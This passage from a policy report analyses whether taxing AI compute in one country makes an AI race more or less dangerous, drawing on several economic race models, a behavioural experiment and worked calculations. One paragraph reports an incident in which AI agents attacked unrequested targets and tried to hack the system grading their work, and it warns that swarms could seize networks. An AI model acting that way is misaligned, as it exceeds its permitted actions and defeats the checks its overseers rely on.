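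This matters most for the finding that a large enough subsidy to one side makes disaster very unlikely. According to Jensen and colleagues, the subsidised side no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. The rival of a heavily taxed country also no longer needs to concentrate on performance, but it gets no cheap compute to use for safety. Jensen and colleagues add that the finding can fail if developers value performance for its own sake, since a developer with no competitor would then still want to improve performance.

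The finding also seems to hold under shared risk only if θ is above 0, a condition the paper does not state. If θ is 0, the unsubsidised side still pays full price for its own safety work, and its system is no easier to secure. In the example behind the table, its system would still have a disaster risk of about 5.6% even if its competitor's compute were free.

Jensen and colleagues also modeled unequal sides, giving one player twice the other's productivity in performance work and asking which of them should get compute at half price. Under shared risk and a low θ, subsidizing the more productive player is less safe than subsidizing the other, because the widening gap pushes the weaker player to cut corners. At a higher θ, subsidizing the more productive player is safer, because it relieves the pressure on the side with the more capable system. Under winner-only risk, subsidizing that player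 is safer whenever θ is above −1. But when θ is very high, subsidizing neither player is safest.

These comparisons mostly rank one subsidy against another, so they do not show whether taxing either side is better than leaving prices alone, but the equations can be used to check particular cases. In the example with a θ of 2, if country A is twice as productive as its rival in performance work, a 50% tax on A lowers its chance of winning from 56% to 53% but leaves the disaster risk from its system at 6.6%. If A is instead the less productive country, the same tax lowers that risk from 5.1% to 4.7%.

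The tax makes the leader's system less capable and so easier to secure, but it also brings the rival closer. Extra performance is worth more in a closer race, so the leader gives up nearly all the safety it would have gained. This doesn't happen to a laggard, because the tax leaves it further behind. So even where θ is high enough to favour higher prices, the leader's developers may become hardly any more careful.

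### When the taxed country is the more cautious one

Jensen and colleagues tested an assumption often made in the case for restraint, that the more safety-minded side should have the advantage. They modeled one player as more cautious by making a disaster twice as harmful to it as to its competitor. Under shared risk and a low θ, subsidizing the more cautious player was worse for safety than giving the same subsidy to its competitor. At a higher θ, which player it was better to subsidize varied. In one example, it was better to help the less cautious player at every θ they tried. When they made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the more cautious player became better at high values of θ.

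Their explanation is that the less cautious player reacts more strongly to pressure. If it falls behind, it sacrifices safety to catch up, and the cautious player may be unable to make up for that. If it gets ahead, it has room to be safer, while the cautious player cuts few corners when behind. Encouragingly for a cautious country considering a tax, its own developers would probably not become reckless in response to the handicap. The argument that the rival would become safer when ahead is weaker for a tax than for a subsidy, again because the rival's safety work gets no cheaper.

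A player may also be more cautious because it believes safety is harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues found that when only the winner can cause a disaster and one player thinks safety is far easier than the other does, it is better to subsidise the player who thinks it is hard. A player who thinks safety is trivially easy spends too little on it, even with an advantage. This result holds only when beliefs differ widely, and it fails under shared risk. It is the closest the paper comes to supporting the fear that taxing a careful side helps a careless one.

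### Fewer resources and the number of competitors

In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether costlier compute improves safety depends on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a threshold that depends on the number of competing firms. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down.

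Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is below or above a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway because a disaster caused by another firm would hurt them too, and racing gives them a chance of winning. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers can then put resources into safety as well as capability. Dziuda concluded that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources".

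A tax takes resources away, so it should have the opposite effects. It should delay AGI regardless of the number of firms. It may also make the eventual system more dangerous if there are few competitors, but should make it safer if there are many. This is an extrapolation, because the result concerns a change that affects every firm, and a one-sided tax affects only some of them. A race between two countries could fall on either side of the threshold where the effect on safety reverses, depending on how many developers each country has.

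The two models can therefore give opposite predictions for the same tax. With two developers and a high θ, costlier compute improves safety in the model of Jensen and colleagues, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give reason to expect the opposite. The likely reason is that a developer with fewer resources builds a less capable system in the first model, but in the second it still builds AGI, only later, so losing resources does not make its goal less dangerous. A tax that only delays the same system is more like the low-θ rows of the table.

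### Delay as a form of care

Postponement can still help if developers learn about safety in the meantime. Neither model allows for such learning, since each developer makes its choices once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the work of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn as a static game for that reason.

In Gan's model, a lab gives safety a fixed 5% of its compute, so a tax cannot make it more careful by raising that share. The tax can only give the lab more time for safety research, and the knowledge from that research builds up month by month. A year of research at that level cuts the danger at every later stage of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

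Suppose a tax led one of three racing labs to cut its research share from 50% to 25%, delaying its arrival by about four months. The chance that this lab's own system causes a catastrophe would fall from about 37% to 30% (calculated here from Gan's results), even though the lab would have done no more safety work per month than before.

Going slower reduces risk only if what a lab learns about safety in the extra time outweighs the danger of running already dangerous systems for more months. Gan shows that if safety research taught the lab nothing, going slower would raise the risk. He also assumes that safety learning does not depend on a lab's total compute. If it does, a tax on all compute might slow that learning too, and the 30% figure would be too favourable.

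### Falling behind and cutting corners

All these models assume that developers calculate the best response to a handicap. People who fall behind may simply take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with pairs of participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. It also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

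Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more often when behind and less often when ahead.

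The evidence about position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, the further ahead a player was, the less likely they were to choose unsafely, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). The pattern weakened or disappeared after a player's own unsafe choice. The experiment also did not include a tax or a disaster that harmed both players, and individuals playing for small stakes may behave differently from national AI industries.

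The opponent's behaviour had a much clearer effect. A taxed country's developers may therefore respond more to whether the rival's developers are skipping precautions than to their own worse position in the race.

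## Does the untaxed rival relax once it is less threatened?

Whether the untaxed rival relaxes depends on its position in the race and on how much it thinks a disaster would harm it. If it is level or ahead, it often has good reason to ease off when a tax slows its competitor, but if it is behind, it usually keeps racing at least until it catches up.

### Why a weaker threat might bring more care

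In race models, countries hurry because they fear that someone else will win, even though haste makes a disaster more likely. If a tax slows its only serious competitor, the untaxed country will probably win anyway, so hurrying improves its chances less but is as dangerous as before. It also has more to lose, since a disaster would destroy a prize it now expects to collect. If these two effects are strong enough, the tax makes the likely winner slower and more careful, and giving it the lead is less dangerous than it looks.

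This argument doesn't depend on goodwill, and AI executives have described their own position in similar terms. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read these remarks as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its competitors did. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn similarly find that a government-backed AI project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious.

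Economists call two sides' actions strategic complements if one side doing more makes the other want to do more too, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. A rival will ease off when its competitor slows down only if speed is a strategic complement for that rival.

In the lottery contest, the country that spends more raises or lowers its effort along with its rival, while the country that spends less moves its effort in the opposite direction from its rival's. A tax that reduces the leader's effort therefore makes the laggard try harder in this model.

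### Stopping once the other side has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest it may also apply to countries such as the US and China. Each firm's technology advances at the same steady speed until the firm stops for good. A firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its competitor's improves. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning profits from its technology.

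A firm continues as long as the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits is larger than the hazard rate of a disaster, in which it would lose everything. Fudenberg and Koh assume that this percentage gain never falls, and may rise, when the competitor's technology is more advanced. A firm whose competitor has fallen back therefore has no more reason to continue than before, and usually less.

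In one of their examples, the firms share a market. If s is a firm's share, its percentage gain from further progress is

β + γ(1 − s)

where β is the growth in the value of the market to a firm as its technology improves, and γ is how strongly a lead shifts market shares, much like decisiveness. The table applies this to a country that stops its developers early. It uses parameters from the paper (β = 0.3, γ = 1 and a hazard of 0.2e<sup>0.4t</sup> at technology level t), but the figures are calculated here.

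| Technology at which the taxing country stops | Technology at which the rival stops | Rival's final market share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 50% | 78% |
| 2 | 2.79 | 69% | 64% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 79% | 54% |
| 0 | 1.91 | 87% | 44% |

The earlier the taxing country stops, the earlier the rival stops too, because a bigger share of the market leaves the rival with less to gain and more to lose. The rival still ends up ahead, and by a wider margin.

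The rival will go to at least 1.91 whatever the other country does, because up to that point progress is worth the danger even for a developer with no serious competitor. Between 1.91 and 3.47, whether the rival keeps going depends on how early the other country stopped. At 3.47 or beyond, the rival stops as soon as the other country has.

If each side immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past 3.47. If both are still racing at that point and one stops, the other no longer gains by continuing, so it stops too. Each side can therefore stop without fear that the other will race ahead. This reasoning is weaker if detection is slow or the sides distrust each other.

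Stopping for good corresponds to a tax heavy enough to end development. The model doesn't cover a milder tax that only slows developers. The rival's response also doesn't make stopping early profitable in this example, because Fudenberg and Koh found that the firm that stops first does best to wait until both reach the upper limit, unless γ is above about 1.8.

### Why the cost of speed matters

The rival in this example slows down even if it is behind, whereas a side that is behind in the lottery contest speeds up. As in Gan's model, speeding up here risks what a side already has rather than costing it money.

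With the market-share rule above, a small step forward raises a side's share s by an amount proportional to s(1 − s), while the loss from a disaster is proportional to s. The ratio of gain to loss is therefore proportional to 1 − s, which falls as the side's share grows. So a side always has less reason to hurry when its competitor slows down, wherever it started. In Gan's model, labs keep some value even if they lose, so a lab that is far enough behind still speeds up when its competitor slows down.

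A government's response therefore depends partly on how likely it thinks disaster is. A government that takes the danger seriously has reason to ease off when its competitor does, while one that thinks disaster unlikely sees mainly the financial cost of racing and will try harder if a tax makes it possible to catch the leader.

Fudenberg and Koh describe three changes to their assumptions that could weaken or reverse their result:

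- The hazard might depend on both firms' technology, as it does under shared risk. A firm that stops would then make continuing safer for the other, which might race for longer. They offer this as a conjecture.
- The danger might persist after everyone stops, because the systems already built remain dangerous. Stopping would then prevent only a further increase in risk. In the example above, two level developers would never find it worthwhile to stop, and the rival of a country that stopped at the outset would continue to about 3.0 instead of 1.91 (calculated here from their revised stopping rule).
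- Firms might be able to restart. Threats to resume racing could then support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

A tax is easy to repeal and existing AI systems stay in use, so the second and third changes both seem realistic.

### A laggard that answers only after catching up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, is another model of two firms, but it lets them pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh think it might apply to the US and China. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than a firm's top speed. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A firm races when it goes at top speed and paces when it advances exactly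 as fast as the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its competitor's does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising hazard. There are three regions:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms never pace for good.
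- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up if both pace instead of racing. The upper cutoff is what one firm gives up by pacing alone. These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the safety threshold. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

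In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level. The leader may race a little further, but then waits for its competitor, the safety threshold or both. The firms pace together only when they are level. If the frontier is already too far above the threshold, the leader doesn't wait, because catching up would take too long.

A taxed leader should therefore not expect its rival to slow down at first. A laggard following this strategy races as hard as it would have without the tax, and eases off only after the leader has lost its whole lead.

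The leader can still gain by holding back. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle region. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead, and whether it gains from slowing down depends on what the laggard does after catching up. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured relative to its initial profits. If it paces until the laggard catches up and the laggard then paces too, it gets 0.370 (calculated here), which is 7% more. If the laggard races throughout, so that the leader has to resume racing, it gets 0.340, which is 1.5% less.

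A tax also differs from the leader's restraint in this model because a firm that paces can race again whenever it wants. In the middle region, that possibility keeps the other firm pacing. Suppose a permanent tax holds one country to the safe speed. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, a rival that has caught up gets 0.400 by pacing and 0.417 by continuing to race alone, so it races. If the taxing country could respond by racing, racing would give the rival only 0.345, so it would pace.

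If the hazard is constant and one country is permanently held to the safe speed, its rival paces only when the hazard is at least (1 − g)α (derived here from the paper's payoffs). So if the government cannot lift the tax, the rival no longer eases off anywhere in the middle region, where it would otherwise have done so for fear of restarting the race.

### How bad a disaster must be for a state to pause

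The table shows how bad a disaster must be for the rival, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before it responds to a pause by pausing too. The figures were calculated for this report from the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel and colleagues. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while a state that pauses has none. They also assume that the loser gets nothing and a small lead in capability matters a lot (W = 1, σ = 0.1).

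| Rival's chance of winning if both states act alike | Rival pauses even though the other state races | Rival pauses if the other state pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 14.8 | 3.1 |

In this example, a pause by one state makes the other much more willing to pause, whatever their positions in the race, so pauses are complements. The rival's position still matters a great deal. A rival that is well ahead pauses if it fears disaster even slightly, whereas one that is well behind pauses only if it thinks a disaster would be about three times as bad as winning would be good. A tax is milder than a pause, so the rival would probably respond less strongly to it.

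### When a laggard gives up, waits or gambles

The models so far are mostly about speed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that decide when to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels, and at the top level the technology is perfectly safe. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at the middle level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to cause a disaster. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail.

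A country's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, between 0 and 1. A laggard weighs the chance of avoiding a loss against the chance of turning that loss into a disaster. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the laggard will certainly lose if it waits, while deploying hastily would give it a 20% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, the chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.06 and the risk of disaster lowers it by 0.077, so it waits. With an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 0.10 and 0.055, so it deploys. If weaker technology gave it only a 5% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if enmity were above about 0.69.

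Stafford and colleagues found a similar pattern in the full model. What matters is enmity multiplied by "low-tech performance", the chance that deploying a basic version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. Under certain conditions on the other parameters, there are three cases:

- If the product is very low, neither state deploys anything until it is perfectly safe, and there is no risk.
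- If it is moderate, the laggard waits. Should it catch up, both states deploy the weaker version, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one.
- If it is high, the laggard gambles on the best version it has. Should it catch up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, so a close race is less dangerous.

The boundary of the no-risk case is twice the disaster risk of a cautious deployment. A state that is level with its rival has an even chance of eventually winning safely if it waits, so deploying early spares it only about half the harm of losing. If a cautious deployment has a 1% risk of disaster and enmity is 0.5, both states wait as long as low-tech performance is at most 4%.

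A tax on the leader helps the laggard catch up, which can raise or lower the risk. In the moderate case, the untaxed laggard goes from waiting to deploying, which is the opposite of relaxing. In the high case, it becomes more careful because it has learned more, not because it feels less threatened. The tax may also leave the laggard behind for some time, and it keeps taking risks during that period.

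If the taxing country is behind, the tax keeps the rival ahead, but the rival may still not relax. It may fear that a desperate laggard will deploy recklessly, and so deploy sooner itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A tax that left the taxing country further behind could make this danger worse. But if that country fell so far behind that it gave up, the danger would disappear.

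Leaders do relax in some cases. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, because it expects both states to be cautious if the laggard catches up, which makes losing its lead less harmful.

Lower enmity never makes disaster more likely in these results. Stafford and colleagues give the example that if America developed a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up, but Russia might. They caution against using their model to justify widening or narrowing technological gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

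*Safety Not Guaranteed* is a preliminary draft, and its main results describe the least dangerous equilibrium when there is more than one. In its model, research costs nothing and proceeds at a fixed rate, so a tax matters only through its effect on which state is ahead. The model therefore cannot show whether a rival would spend less on research once a tax slowed its competitor.

### Decisive races and visible gaps

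*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also models two states. It keeps the main features of *Racing to the Precipice* but adds luck, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. Decisiveness is how strongly the scores determine the winner. If it is very low, cutting corners barely improves a state's odds, and both states take as much care as they can. In most cases, a more decisive race is more dangerous.

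When both states know each other's capabilities and the race is extremely decisive, the leader's care approaches its lead divided by enmity, as in the original model. The laggard's care approaches the leader's care multiplied by (1 minus enmity). The table applies these formulas to a tax that lowers the taxing country's capability by 0.1 when enmity is 0.5.

| Taxing country before the tax | Gap between the states | Untaxed rival's care |
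|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.2 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

The rival takes more care if it was level or ahead and less if it was behind. This matches the pattern of effort in the lottery contest, even though the two models have different rules and describe different choices.

Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile, capable laggard becomes safer as it catches up. In their model, the laggard catches up by learning, and its new knowledge makes a given level of performance safer. This conflicts with the prediction of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in whose model a smaller gap brings no such knowledge and only makes cutting corners more rewarding. A tax that slows the leader doesn't by itself teach the laggard anything about safety, so the Emery-Xu model seems the better guide to the tax's immediate effect. The Stafford model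 becomes more relevant if the laggard uses the extra time to learn.

States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, and cut corners if they turn out to be close. Unless decisiveness is high, the first effect is stronger, so the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. In the paper's main numerical example, this reverses at a decisiveness of 6.

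Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. In the space race, the gap was small and visible. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The US launched its own satellite four months later. But most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.

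A state that believes it is behind but can't see the actual gap may speed up, as the US did in the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the US would back down, but the US built missiles quickly instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since many other things influenced each decision.

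Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states take less care when the loser's development can contribute to a disaster, because each state's precautions then protect against only part of the danger and each relies partly on the other's. In the version of the model where neither state knows its own or the other's capabilities, care falls by a quarter if winner and loser contribute equally and enmity is 0.5, unless care was already at its maximum (calculated here from their formula). When risk is shared, the untaxed rival may therefore be taking less care even before a tax on the other country makes it ease off.

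### Whether people answer restraint with restraint

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han bears on this question because players responded strongly to their opponents' last choice. To interpret this, the researchers simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk from unsafe development was 10%, always being unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then respond to the opponent. At 90%, it was to start safe and then respond in the same way.

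These results come from a version of the simulation in which success strongly influences which strategies spread. A noisier version fitted the players' behaviour better, and in it no single strategy dominated as clearly. Still, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one side's restraint leads the other to hold back only if the danger is high enough.

### Conditions for easing off

The table shows what the models' results imply for an untaxed rival under different conditions. The lottery contest is a general model that fits either firms or states.

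| Rival's response | Condition | Model | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eases off | It was level or ahead, and speed costs money | Lottery contest | Either |
| Eases off | Continuing puts its whole stake at risk, and it sees the taxing country stop early | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Firms |
| Eases off after drawing level | The hazard is moderate, both expect pacing, and the taxing country could race again | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Firms |
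| Pauses | The taxing country pauses, and the rival thinks a disaster would be bad enough | Roussel and colleagues | States |
| Takes more care | It was level or ahead, the race is very decisive, and both can see the gap | Emery-Xu and colleagues | States |
| Does not respond | It has yet to reach the point where even a developer without a serious competitor would stop | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Firms |
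| Does not respond | The hazard is low, or the rival is still behind | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Firms |
| Speeds up | It was behind, and speed costs money | Lottery contest | Either |
| Takes less care | It was behind, the tax narrows a visible gap, and the race is very decisive | Emery-Xu and colleagues | States |
| Starts deploying | It was waiting, enmity is moderate, and the tax lets it catch up | Stafford and colleagues | States |
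| May deploy sooner | It is ahead and fears a reckless gamble by the taxing country | Stafford and colleagues | States |

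## When does a one-sided tax raise the overall risk of disaster?

If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, a one-sided tax raises the risk when the rival is less careful than the taxing country and neither side increases its care enough to offset the rival's better chance of winning. If either side's development can cause a disaster, the tax raises the risk only if it makes at least one side less careful.

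### The argument from the less careful rival

Applied to a tax, the argument that restraint hands victory to a less careful rival has four premises:

- The tax lowers the taxing country's chance of winning.
- The rival is less careful than the taxing country.
- The rival does not improve enough, once the tax has helped it, to make up the difference.
- The winner's care decides whether there is a disaster.

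The argument also assumes, usually without saying so, that the tax does not make the taxing country's own developers much safer.

In the lottery contest, a tax always lowers the taxing country's chance of winning. Whether the rival is less careful depends on the countries involved and cannot be determined from a race model.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the broader belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that regulation does not slow a country much, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. This objection applies poorly to a tax, which raises costs without clarifying what a developer may do or what it is liable for.

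### Who has made the argument

Fudenberg and Koh write that Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Tyler Cowen and others worry that a rival will press ahead if one side slows down. These three have quite different reasons for the worry.

Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it. He dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity, so his argument is political and does not depend on how careful China is. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the danger from AI itself seriously in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down for safety when it mattered most. A tax would use up some of that lead before then.

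The economist Cowen argued in March 2026 that America would lose the AI arms race if it either nationalised AI development or slowed it, according to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026). He based his case against nationalisation on how well organisations work. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had predicted that AI companies would become part of a government-led security project. Cowen has also written that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. Cowen's two claims about slowing AI are compatible if one country can slow itself down without slowing the world.

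Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, shares the worry but still wants to slow down. He writes that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He proposes that companies in democracies slow down together, with government help, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He believes coordinated pacing would preserve the US lead, which a US-only tax would reduce. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also makes a claim close to the premise about care, that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

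His proposal calls for coordination, but Leavy (2026) still used the argument against it within days, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### Splitting the change in risk

Let p be the taxing country's win probability, a the chance of disaster if it wins, and b the chance of disaster if the rival wins. Under winner-only risk, the overall risk is

p·a + (1 − p)·b

If p′, a′ and b′ are the values after the tax, the change in risk is the sum of three parts:

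- (p − p′)(b − a), the effect of who wins
- p′(a′ − a), the effect of the taxing country's change in care
- (1 − p′)(b′ − b), the effect of the rival's change in care

This split, like the calculations that follow, is worked out here and does not come from the papers.

In the earlier example of two evenly matched countries, the risk of disaster is 10% if the taxing country wins and 30% if the rival wins, or 20% overall. In the lottery contest, a 50% tax cuts the taxing country's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. If neither side changes its care, the overall risk rises to 22%, because the rival's chance of winning goes up by ten percentage points and the risk of disaster is 20 points higher if it wins.

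The rival could cancel this increase by lowering its risk from 30% to about 26.7%. The taxing country would have to halve its risk, from 10% to 5%, to do the same. Each point the rival cuts lowers the overall risk more because the rival is now more likely to win. The two countries could also bring the total back to 20% together if the taxing country lowered its risk to 8% and the rival lowered its risk to 28%.

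The table repeats the calculation for the three starting positions used earlier, with the same 50% tax and the same risks of 10% and 30%.

| Taxing country before the tax | Its win probability | Overall risk if care stays the same | Rival's risk needed to cancel the rise | Taxing country's risk needed to cancel the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% → 40% | 20.0% → 22.0% | 26.7% | 5.0% |
| Leader | 67% → 57% | 16.7% → 18.6% | 25.6% | 6.7% |
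| Laggard | 40% → 31% | 22.0% → 23.8% | 27.3% | 4.0% |

In the lottery contest, if the taxing country's care stays the same, the rival must close a fraction p·t/(1 + t) of the gap between the two countries' risks to keep the overall risk from rising. Here t is the tax rate and p is the taxing country's chance of winning before the tax. If the two countries start with equal chances, a 50% tax requires the rival to close one sixth of the gap, and no tax, however high, requires it to close more than half.

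The models differ on whether a rival would improve by the required sixth. In the earlier example based on Jensen and colleagues' equations, a 50% tax lowered an evenly matched rival's risk from 5.0% to 4.9% at best. The same proportional improvement here would lower the rival's risk from 30% to about 29%, well short of the 26.7% needed. In the very decisive race modelled by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the response is much larger, and an evenly matched rival goes from taking no care to taking a fifth of the maximum. A government that relies on its rival to offset the tax is therefore assuming that the race is one in which rivals respond strongly.

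A one-sided tax looks like the worst bet for the country in the lead. Its rival's safety must improve the most for the tax to lower the overall risk, yet this is the case in which the rival speeds up in the lottery contest and takes less care in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. If taxing the leader raised the rival's risk from 30% to 33%, the overall risk would rise from 16.7% to 19.9%.

The taxing country also can't easily make up the difference itself. In the earlier calculation from Gan's model, a lab that halved its research share cut the risk from its own system by about a fifth, but a country level with its rival needs to cut its risk by half.

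### When the loser can also cause the disaster

Under shared risk, the overall chance of disaster is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), or 37% in the example. This does not depend on p, so the first of the three parts is zero and any improvement in care lowers the overall risk. If the tax led the taxing country to cut its risk to 8% and the rival to cut its risk to 28%, the overall risk would fall from 37% to about 34%, whereas under winner-only risk the same improvements would leave the overall risk unchanged.

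The contrast is sharper for a tax so heavy that the taxing country abandons the race. If the rival's own risk stays at 30%, the overall risk is also 30% under both assumptions. That is up from 20% if only the winner's system is dangerous, but down from 37% if both countries' systems are. Many real cases probably lie in between, with the loser's system sometimes getting far enough to be dangerous. In this example, leaving the race lowers the overall risk if the loser's system would get that far in more than about 59% of races.

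The 37% figure assumes that the two systems fail independently. If they tend to fail for the same reasons, perhaps because both countries use similar methods, the combined risk is lower. In the extreme case where the taxing country's system fails only when the rival's does too, the combined risk is 30%, and the taxing country would not reduce it by leaving the race.

### Which accidents fit which assumption

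Winner-only risk, the assumption that only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster, fits a disaster caused by the first superintelligence if that system can stop every competing project. The loser then never finishes its own system.

The assumption of shared risk suits accidents that happen before anyone has won the race, because a country in second place could cause one too. Amodei describes one such accident, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. It hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He says milder incidents have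 happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Misuse is also better treated as a shared risk. Amodei points out that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. An attacker with a choice of capable systems will use the least protected one, whichever country is ahead. A tax that makes the taxing country's developers more careful does little to prevent misuse if the rival's system remains available and poorly protected.

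In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how advanced the leading system is, whichever country owns it. If the two countries are equally advanced, taxing one does not reduce the danger while the other keeps going at full speed. Taxing a leader reduces the danger only until the rival gets as far as the leader would have without the tax. Developers in the model do not separately choose how careful to be, so a careless rival is no more dangerous than a careful one with the same capability.

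The argument that a one-sided tax raises risk by helping a less careful rival is strongest for a single, final accident caused by the winner's system. It is much weaker for the kinds of incident that have already happened.

### If the rival wins safely

A government may also fear that a rival will win the race without a disaster and then misuse its power. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei described China's government as autocratic, with a high-tech surveillance state, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

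Enmity measures this political stake. Suppose it is 0.5 in the example with level countries and winner-only risk. The tax raises the chance that the rival wins safely from 35% (0.5 × 0.7) to 42% (0.6 × 0.7). Each of those seven percentage points counts half as much as a point of disaster risk, so together they are equivalent to 3.5 points of disaster risk, on top of the two points of actual disaster risk.

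This makes the tax much harder to justify. If the taxing country's care does not change, the rival would now have to reduce its risk from 30% to below 12%, whereas 26.7% was enough before. Part of the reason is that a more careful rival is also more likely to win safely, which the government counts as a loss. Above an enmity of 0.64, even a perfectly safe rival system would not be enough to justify the tax. Above 0.8, the government would reject the tax even if it made both countries' systems perfectly safe.

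A one-sided tax can make a rival victory more likely without changing the overall risk of disaster. If a victory by either country carried a 10% risk of disaster, the tax would leave the overall risk at 10% but raise the chance that the rival wins safely from 45% to 54%. Evidence that the rival is careful therefore weakens the safety argument against the tax but strengthens the political argument, that the tax helps the rival win. A government that uses both arguments should say how much weight it gives to each.

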